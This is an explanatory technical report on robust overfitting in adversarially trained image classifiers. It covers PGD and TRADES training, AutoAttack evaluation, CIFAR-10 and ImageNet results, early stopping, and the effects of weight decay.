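# Robust Overfitting in Adversarially Trained Neural Networks

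## What is adversarial training, and how is its success measured?

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool by training them on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause mistakes, rather than on the original inputs alone. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, where it has been the main empirical defence since about 2017. In a long enough training run, however, accuracy on altered test images peaks and then falls, while accuracy on altered training images keeps climbing. Researchers call this decline in test accuracy robust overfitting.

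### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a model may label a photograph of a cat correctly, then label it a truck after a change no person would notice.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that size. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets an attack raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 on the original 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes.

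The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow quite different attacks, so accuracies under the two norms are not comparable. A 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels has 3,072 values. Changing each value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 128/255 common for such images. That ℓ2 budget would allow a single value to change by half the scale, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow.

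### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as predictions get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

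Here x is an input, y its label and δ the perturbation. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, given the current weights. The defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. The expectation is over the whole distribution 𝒟 of possible inputs, which is unavailable in practice, so training uses an average over a finite set of examples instead. A low worst-case loss on those examples does not guarantee a low worst-case loss on new images.

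The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a deep network in practice, so the case for the method is partly experimental. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at many different points within the perturbation budget but reached very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. For the outer problem, they cited Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient computed at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial training loss still fell steadily.

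### One step of the attack

The usual attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, despite the name.) It starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats two operations, written here for the ℓ∞ norm with step size α:

$$\tilde{\delta} = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde{\delta},\,\varepsilon),\,-\varepsilon\big)$$

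For example, an attack with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 might so far have raised one colour value from 120/255 in the original image to 127/255. If the gradient at that value is positive, a further increase would raise the loss, so the attack adds 2/255. This brings the total change to 9/255, which is over budget, so the second operation clips the change to 8/255 and the value ends at 128/255. If a neighbouring value has a change of −3/255 and a negative gradient, its change becomes −5/255 and needs no clipping. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it is the same size on steep and shallow slopes. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1, so an original value of 252/255 can rise by at most 3/255, whatever the budget.

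PGD adversarial training runs this loop on every batch of images against the current model, then updates the weights once on the perturbed batch. With N attack steps, training takes roughly N times as long as standard training (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*). A faster alternative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step.

TRADES is the best-known variant. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated accuracy from stability:

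$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second penalizes predictions that change under perturbation, without using the true label. The weight 1/λ, usually 6, sets the balance between the two terms. In the 2019 experiments on small colour photographs, raising it from 1 to 6 lowered the published Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (ℓ∞, ε = 0.031) from 49.14% to 56.61%.

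### The usual experiment

Those photographs come from CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most results on robust overfitting. It holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Most experiments use residual networks, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and needs relatively little compute. A Wide ResNet has many more channels per layer, takes longer to train and reaches higher accuracy.

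The training recipe is nearly as standard as the data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used batches of 128 images, which gives about 78,000 weight updates. Before each update, they ran a PGD attack with ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also applied a mild penalty on large weights (weight decay of 0.0005). The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. These two drops are important later in this report.

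### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Some papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

The attack has to be stated because a network's robust accuracy depends on it. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

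Researchers studying overfitting often make two comparisons. The first is the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data. A model with 90% robust accuracy on training data and 50% on test data would have a gap of 40 points. The second compares checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during a run. The usual measure of robust overfitting is the drop in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint, where that accuracy is highest, to the final checkpoint at the end of the run. Rice and colleagues average the final accuracy over the last five epochs to smooth out noise.

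Evaluating a network with plain PGD can badly overstate its robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss it normally maximizes as two of the reasons. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. An attack that uses another loss or no gradient at all can still succeed against the same network.

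Their answer, AutoAttack, combines four attacks without any settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that stays unchanged when the network's output scores are rescaled, aimed at several wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

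AutoAttack counts an example as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Varied attacks are needed because a model can resist one and fail against others. The CIFAR-10 defence of Atzmon and colleagues (2019) had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under the first attack alone, but 40.22% under all four. For all but one of 49 published models without random components, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

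The corrections were smaller for PGD adversarial training. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 53.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet that Rice and colleagues had saved near its peak, compared with a reported figure of about 58%. A difference of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack is therefore normal, and a claimed remedy that raises only the PGD figure deserves suspicion. AutoAttack remains in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench, a public ranking scored with it, as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

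### Overfitting, and why few people expected it here

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The classical remedies are to penalise complexity or stop training early. Researchers were studying early stopping for neural networks around 1990.

Deep learning made concern about overfitting seem outdated. Large networks can reach zero training error, in effect memorising the training set, and still classify new images well. Test performance often keeps improving after that point, a pattern known as double descent. Rice and colleagues describe the resulting practice of using very large networks and training them for as long as possible. Practitioners saved the best checkpoint, but this rarely made a difference in standard training because that checkpoint was usually at or near the end of the run. In adversarial training, the best checkpoint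 cannot be expected to come so late.

Some explanations of robust overfitting concern the weight loss landscape, which is how the adversarial loss changes as the weights move and the data stays fixed. PGD explores a different landscape, in which the input moves and the weights stay fixed. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around the current weights, and a flat region is one where it rises slowly. The Hessian describes this curvature with a table of second derivatives, which give the change in slope in each direction as any weight moves. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature along the most steeply curving direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d along that direction raises the loss by about half the eigenvalue times d². With d = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 100 means a rise of about 0.5, and an eigenvalue of 1 means a rise of about 0.005. A ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights,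 so its full Hessian is too large to write out. Researchers instead estimate the largest eigenvalue, or perturb the weights and measure how the loss changes.

### A different failure with a similar name

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse in robust accuracy during training with single-step attacks. Robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even when training uses a strong multi-step attack. Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, after seeing robust accuracy under PGD fall abruptly to 0%, even on the training data. One of their ResNet-18 models, trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from an unperturbed start, finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Starting FGSM from a random perturbation prevented the collapse at that budget if the step was not too large, but *Understanding and Improving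 Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the collapse returns at larger budgets. Rice and colleagues tell the two apart by running a stronger attack on the training set, which exposes catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting appears only on held-out data, under the same attack used in training. They also saw the gradual decline in FGSM runs that never collapsed, which is good evidence that the two are separate. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that both involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns, as does ordinary overfitting. Even if that is right, a PGD check on a training batch will detect only catastrophic overfitting.

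## What happens to robust accuracy when adversarial training runs too long?

Robust test accuracy usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines for the rest of the run. Rice and colleagues documented this in 2020 on four image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

### The CIFAR-10 curve

Their main example repeats the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, using the 200-epoch recipe described earlier. The network is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. The test attack is the same 10-step PGD attack used in training.

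Training looks normal for the first 100 epochs. The learning rate then drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and robust test accuracy jumps, reaching 56.8% shortly afterwards. After that it only declines, and a second learning rate cut at epoch 150 does not reverse the decline. Robust accuracy averages 48.6% over the last five epochs. On the 10,000 test images, the final network withstands the attack on about 820 fewer images than it did at its peak.

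Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising throughout this decline. Robust training loss continues to fall substantially, while robust test loss rises.

The 8.2-point drop is too large to be noise within the run, because robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.41 points over the last five epochs. The best checkpoint is the highest of many noisy measurements, which inflates the drop somewhat, but fluctuations of that size would explain only a small part of it. The standard deviation does not measure how much the result would vary after retraining from a new random start.

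### How far training and test accuracy separate

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a pre-activation ResNet-18, a variant that normalizes before each convolution instead of after it, on CIFAR-10 with the same schedule and attack. After 200 epochs, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training set and 43% on the test set, a robust generalization gap of 41 points. They note that the corresponding gap on clean images in standard training is always below 10 points.

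Robust test accuracy in their run peaked at epoch 103, and the remaining 97 epochs, nearly half of the training time, left the network less robust than it was at that peak. Training robustness was only about 60% when the decline began, so the network still misclassified about four in ten of its perturbed training images and was far from having memorized them all.

The gap also grew much more than test accuracy fell. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint with the same kind of network had 53.3% robust test accuracy. Combining the two papers gives a rough estimate that training robustness rose by about 24 points in the second half of the run, while test robustness fell by about 10. Most of the final gap thus comes from gains on the training set that did not carry over to new images. A method could shrink the gap by fitting the training set less well, without making the network more robust on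 new images.

### Clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy rises slightly while robust test accuracy declines. The Wide ResNet classified 86.1% of unperturbed test images correctly at its best robust checkpoint and 86.6% at the end of training. That is about 50 more images, compared with about 820 fewer perturbed images classified correctly. Someone who monitored only clean test accuracy and robust training accuracy would see both improve and have no reason to stop training.

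This pattern is common but not universal. The table gives Rice and colleagues' full results, with clean accuracy measured at the same two points as robust accuracy. Their default network was a pre-activation ResNet-18, but they used the Wide ResNet for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training method | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) |
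|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| SVHN | PGD | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 46.3 | 40.2 | 6.1 | 86.4 → 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | ℓ2, 128/255 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 89.5 → 90.1 |
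| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 84.1 → 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | ℓ2, 128/255 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 4.6 | 84.3 → 66.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 |
| ImageNet | PGD | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
| ImageNet | PGD | ℓ2, inconsistently reported | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 → 36.8 |

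Clean accuracy rises in eight of the twelve runs, by at most 1.4 points. It falls by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 under ℓ2, and by 13.5 to 23.1 points with TRADES under ℓ2 and in both ImageNet runs. Clean accuracy therefore holds up in the ℓ∞ runs on small images, but it does not always hold up in adversarial training.

### Other datasets and norms

Robust accuracy falls in every row. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers in ten digit classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, with only 500 training images each. Its ℓ∞ drop was 6.7 points, compared with 8.2 on CIFAR-10, but was proportionally larger because the network started from a much lower peak. The network lost almost a quarter of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10.

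On the three small-image datasets, PGD training loses less robust accuracy under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ budget. The smallest drop in the table, 1.2 points on SVHN, is the least certain, because picking the best checkpoint from a noisy run could account for a noticeable share of it.

In the SVHN runs, unlike in the others, robust test accuracy began to fall before any cut in the learning rate. In the ℓ2 run, the decline started after the ninth epoch. Robust overfitting therefore does not strictly require a cut, though the SVHN runs started with a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value, which may have had the same effect as an early cut.

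### ImageNet

The largest drops come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These results need the most caution because Rice and colleagues continued training two robust models that Engstrom and colleagues had released in 2019, rather than training networks from scratch.

The ℓ∞ model's training logs were missing, and its checkpoint showed only that it had already trained for at least one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001. Its robust accuracy started at 33.6%. With further training at the same rate, it rose to 37.3% at the best checkpoint, then gradually fell to 14.5%. The ℓ2 model had trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least ten more at 0.01. Its robust accuracy changed little until the learning rate dropped to 0.001, then fell to 5.2%.

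Both runs were noisy enough that the published curves show averages over ten epochs. For the ℓ∞ model, the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 8.87 points, so a single checkpoint could be far from the 14.5% average. The decline is still clear, because five values with that average and standard deviation cannot include one above about 32%, well below the 37.3% peak.

Whether the ImageNet results show the same phenomenon as CIFAR-10 is less clear. Clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points in the ℓ∞ run, with a standard deviation of 14.32 points over the last five epochs. Such large swings may reflect unstable training as well as robust overfitting. The ImageNet results support the claim that long training can ruin a robust model, but the smaller datasets give better evidence that robust accuracy can fall while clean accuracy stays steady.

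The size of the ℓ2 attack is also uncertain. The published conference version gives the budget as 76/255 in its main table and 128/255 in the text, but the preprint's appendix describes training within a radius of 3, using seven steps of 0.5 each. A radius of 3 equals 765/255, so 76/255 could be a misprint with the last digit missing. A step of 0.5 also fits a radius of 3 better, since it would exceed a budget of 76/255 (about 0.30) and use up almost all of a budget of 128/255 (about 0.50). The budget is therefore most likely 3, but the paper doesn't confirm this, and comparing the 37.0% and 5.2% with results from other ImageNet models is unreliable until the budget is checked.

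### TRADES and single-step training

Switching the training objective to TRADES does not remove the decline. The Wide ResNet's robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack still fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

Rice and colleagues trained two networks with ℓ∞ TRADES, each on both their usual 200-epoch schedule and the 100-epoch schedule from the TRADES paper, which cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. Three of the four runs clearly overfitted. The exception was the ResNet-18 on the short schedule, probably because the run ended before a network of that size had time to overfit.

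The ℓ2 TRADES result is weaker evidence. The public TRADES code had no ℓ2 settings for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues reused the attack settings from their PGD runs. The best checkpoint reached only 46.4% robust accuracy, compared with 71.6% for PGD training at the same budget. This gap suggests that the settings suited TRADES badly, which may also explain why clean accuracy fell by 18.2 points.

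The FGSM step size that Wong and colleagues had recommended for single-step training, 10/255, eventually caused catastrophic overfitting, so Rice and colleagues reduced it to 7/255 for a 200-epoch run. Robust accuracy then fell gradually from 46.3% to 40.2% under the ℓ∞ attack, while clean accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.6%. PGD training shows a similar pattern, although it uses a much stronger attack. A 50-epoch FGSM run, in which the learning rate rose to 0.2 and then fell back to zero, finished near its peak, at 46.8% robust accuracy. This depended on choosing the right number of epochs, because the decline returned in longer runs.

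### Does the decline still appear?

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) reproduced robust overfitting in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the schedule and training attack from the 2020 recipe. Robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%, a drop of 5.3 points. They do not name the test attack they used. The peak is 5.5 points below the 53.3% that Rice and colleagues measured with 10-step PGD, which would be consistent with a stronger test attack, so the sizes of the two drops are not directly comparable.

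Wei and colleagues also measured how much the network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the peak, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. The drop coincides with the loss of robustness, but the measurement alone cannot show that one causes the other.

*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024, revised 2026) reports a second replication, using the same type of network, dataset, budget and learning-rate schedule. Robust test accuracy rises quickly after the first learning-rate cut and then falls, while robust training error continues to decrease.

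These replications confirm that the original result is reproducible, but they hardly test newer training methods. Both keep the 200-epoch schedule from 2020, and the CIFAR-10 runs described here use only the standard training set. Many stronger methods add large numbers of generated images, which changes how often the network sees each example and so could change how much it overfits.

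## How much of the reported progress did early stopping match?

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy instead of the final one. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that this alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, then regarded as the state of the art, and concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent improvements. Later tests support much of that claim, although TRADES kept a lead of about one to two points on large networks when both methods used the same weight decay.

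### The comparison with TRADES

TRADES, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under a similar attack. This looked like a large advance, but the two training runs continued for different lengths of time after their first learning rate cut. The public TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, when robust accuracy is near its peak, while Mądry and colleagues kept training for 100 epochs after their first cut.

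Rice and colleagues gave PGD training the same advantage by training a Wide ResNet with plain PGD and keeping its best checkpoint. Its robust accuracy against the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper was 57.7%, 1.1 points above the published TRADES figure. The two methods are therefore close if both stop at the peak. They are also close if both run for the full 200 epochs, where TRADES ended at 49.4% and PGD training at 48.6%.

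The result also holds under a slightly stronger attack. Rice and colleagues' own version of PGD lowered robust accuracy to 55.0% for TRADES and 56.8% for PGD training, which widened the gap to 1.8 points.

The claim about "virtually all" improvements goes beyond what this experiment tested. Rice and colleagues also meant it to cover logit pairing, feature denoising and matrix estimation, but they retrained only TRADES. For the others, the argument is indirect, that a baseline that matches the strongest method should match weaker ones too. This is reasonable if the published numbers are comparable, but later work gave reason to doubt that they are.

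### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Rice and colleagues got the 57.7% by measuring test accuracy after every epoch and reporting the best checkpoint. This selection leaks information from the test set, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the network would do on new images.

They replied by repeating the selection with a proper validation set. They held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on the rest, and used the held-out images to decide which checkpoint to keep. That checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images.

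A validation set of 1,000 images is enough to choose a checkpoint, even though its sampling error is about 1.6 points. Every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so much of the error cancels when comparing epochs. The decline in robust accuracy is also far larger than the error, at around 10 points for this kind of network. The chosen epoch might well be next to the true peak rather than at it, but the loss in accuracy would be small. The set also requires little extra computation, since attacking 1,000 images once per epoch adds only about 2% to the number of images attacked.

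Rice and colleagues report this check only for the smaller network, not for the Wide ResNet in the TRADES comparison. If the selection bias for the Wide ResNet was also around 0.2 points, it would not change the outcome of that comparison.

### Other remedies on their own

If early stopping works because it prevents overfitting, other standard remedies for overfitting might work as well or better. Rice and colleagues tried five of them, one at a time, on the pre-activation ResNet-18. Two penalize the network's weights, ℓ1 according to their absolute values and ℓ2 according to their squares. The standard recipe already includes a mild ℓ2 penalty as weight decay. Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, labels them with an ordinary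 classifier, and fills half of each batch with them.

Rice and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the penalties, for cutout and for mixup, and reported the best. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under the 10-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, except the one for early stopping, which is for the checkpoint chosen on validation data.

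| Remedy | Final robust accuracy (%) | Best robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 53.1 | 53.3 | 0.2 | 81.8 → 81.8 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0 | 51.4 | 4.4 | 84.6 → 84.1 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8 | 53.6 | 8.8 | 85.1 → 84.3 |
| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 | 2.1 | 83.6 → 83.2 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 → 76.7 |
| Semi-supervised data | 52.9 | 59.8 | 6.9 | 82.8 → 77.0 |

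The ℓ2 row corrects two errors in Rice and colleagues' paper. Its main table lists the drop as 55.2 points, which is the final robust error. A more detailed table in the appendix lists the correct drop, 8.8 points, but gives the final robust accuracy as 48.6%. Only 44.8% is consistent with both that drop and the best checkpoint's robust accuracy.

None of the remedies, when trained to the end, did better than early stopping. The ℓ2 penalty barely helped, judging by Wu, Xia and Wang's network of the same type, which finished at about 43% with the standard recipe. Stronger penalties removed the decline only by preventing the network from fitting the training data well, so its training and test accuracy stayed close together and low. Cutout came closest among the methods that use no extra data, finishing 1.9 points below early stopping in robust accuracy but 1.4 points above it in clean accuracy.

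The column of best results shows whether a remedy adds anything once early stopping is also in use. The penalties, cutout, and mixup add essentially nothing. Mixup had the highest peak of the four, but it was only 0.4 points above early stopping alone, which is too small a gain to mean much after a search over settings. The ℓ1 penalty lowered the peak by 1.9 points.

Semi-supervised data is the clear exception, with a peak 6.5 points higher. Rice and colleagues attribute most of its 6.9-point drop between the best and final checkpoints to noise. Robust test accuracy still varied by almost 10 points after training had converged, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points over the last five epochs, but the smoothed curve stayed fairly flat. Early stopping helps here by catching a good epoch in a noisy run, not by avoiding a steady decline. A large difference between the best and final checkpoints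 therefore does not always indicate robust overfitting.

### What early stopping gives up

Early stopping avoids the decline in test robustness by ending training before the network has fitted its training set. In Wu, Xia and Wang's ResNet-18, and in Wide ResNets of every width that Rice and colleagues tried, the best checkpoint had lower robust accuracy on the training data than the final one. A method that kept learning from the training images without losing test robustness might do better.

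Early stopping can also mean giving up some clean accuracy because, as *Soften to Defend* (2024) points out, the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best clean accuracy. In the ℓ∞ runs on small images described earlier, the loss in clean accuracy was at most 1.4 points. The code release for *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) claims that averaging weights and softening labels gives a better trade-off between the two accuracies than early stopping.

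### Which gains survived controlled comparisons?

Early stopping could not by itself explain how PGD training caught up with TRADES, because TRADES had also stopped early. Rice and colleagues' PGD network was also more robust than the 2017 network even at the end of training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the explanation in training settings that papers rarely discuss.

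They found little consistency in training settings across the 21 methods they tabulated. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. TRADES used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training.

This small difference had a large effect. Pang and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with plain PGD on CIFAR-10 and kept the best checkpoint of each run. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 49.5% to 56.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. This is partly because networks with less weight decay start overfitting sooner. But weight decay does more than postpone overfitting, since the networks with less of it were still less robust when Pang and colleagues cut their learning rate earlier, just before the decline would have begun.

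The next table compares PGD training with TRADES at equal weight decay. All runs lasted 110 epochs and used ε = 8/255, the same activation function and the same batch normalization setting. The results are for each run's checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD. The two numbers after "Wide ResNet" are its depth and width factor.

| Network | Weight decay | Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
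|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | 0.0002 | PGD | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | 0.0002 | TRADES | 84.5 | 54.6 | 50.9 |
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | 0.0005 | PGD | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | 0.0005 | TRADES | 84.0 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| Wide ResNet 34-20 | 0.0005 | PGD | 87.0 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| Wide ResNet 34-20 | 0.0005 | TRADES | 85.9 | 57.4 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | PGD | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
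| ResNet-18 | 0.0005 | TRADES | 80.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 |

These results nearly reproduce Rice and colleagues' finding and also explain it. On the 34-10 network, PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005 beats TRADES with 0.0002 by 2.0 points under 10-step PGD, close to the 1.8 points Rice and colleagues measured. When both methods use 0.0005, TRADES leads by 0.8 points under PGD and 1.6 under AutoAttack. The ranking also depends on the attack, since on the 34-20 network PGD training is slightly ahead under PGD but TRADES is 1.0 point ahead under AutoAttack.

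TRADES's lead is probably not due to chance. When Pang and colleagues trained a 34-10 TRADES network five times, the standard deviation of its AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.10 points, although they did not report repeated runs for PGD training. The lead is still small, and on ResNet-18 it shrinks to about half a point. TRADES also has lower clean accuracy in every pair, by 1.1 to 2.3 points, so it gains some of its robustness by giving up clean accuracy, as expected from its objective.

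Roughly a quarter of the original TRADES improvement remains. The published networks were 10.8 points apart, but the gap is 2.5 points under 10-step PGD when both methods use TRADES's weight decay and are stopped at their best checkpoints. The fraction is only a rough estimate because the two comparisons use different networks and attacks.

Public rankings had hidden the benefit of TRADES. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests put Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network at 53.4% and the published TRADES network at 53.1%, but Pang and colleagues list the PGD network as twice as wide. When they retrained TRADES at that larger width with a weight decay of 0.0005, it reached 54.4%, above every other method without extra data in the ranking at the time.

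Other proposals had mixed results in the same study:

- Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed stopping the attack early on each training image, so that the network trains on milder examples. On the 34-10 network this raised clean accuracy by more than 2 points and cost at most 1.1 points under 10-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.8 points.
- Raising the learning rate or the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training made almost no difference.
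- Mild label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, added up to 0.8 points under AutoAttack.
- Replacing the usual activation function with a smooth one added 0.5 points under AutoAttack on the 34-10 network with PGD training, and 1.4 points on ResNet-18 with TRADES.

Early stopping matched most of the progress reported up to early 2020, though this was partly due to good weight decay. The largest gain that early stopping did not match came from extra data. Adversarial weight perturbation, also from 2020, may be another, and a later section examines it. Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their conclusions may not hold for other datasets.

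### Best and final results in recent papers

Rice and colleagues urged researchers to select models on validation data and to examine whole learning curves. Recent work on robust overfitting shows how robust accuracy changes after its peak. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) report both the best and final figures, and Xu and Zhang's paper, revised in 2026, tracks robust accuracy throughout training. Reporting both checkpoints lets readers tell whether a method raises the peak or only prevents the later decline.

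*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which measures robustness for another purpose, uses AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 validation images per model. The sampling error on that many images can reach 1.6 points. That is small enough to detect large differences between models, but it is about as large as the lead TRADES kept over early-stopped PGD training.

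## How do perturbation size, network size and training length change the decline?

Robust overfitting is slight at small perturbation budgets but substantial at 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10. Wider networks are more robust at both the best and the final checkpoint, but they still lose several points of robust accuracy between the two. Longer training makes the decline larger for at least the first few hundred epochs, although a large network trained for about 1,000 epochs can start to recover.

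### Perturbation size

In 2025, Wei and colleagues trained the same pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. They kept the 200-epoch schedule and set each of the ten attack steps to a quarter of the budget, so the attack could cross the allowed range equally well at every budget. At 2/255, robust test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak, and the decline grew with the budget.

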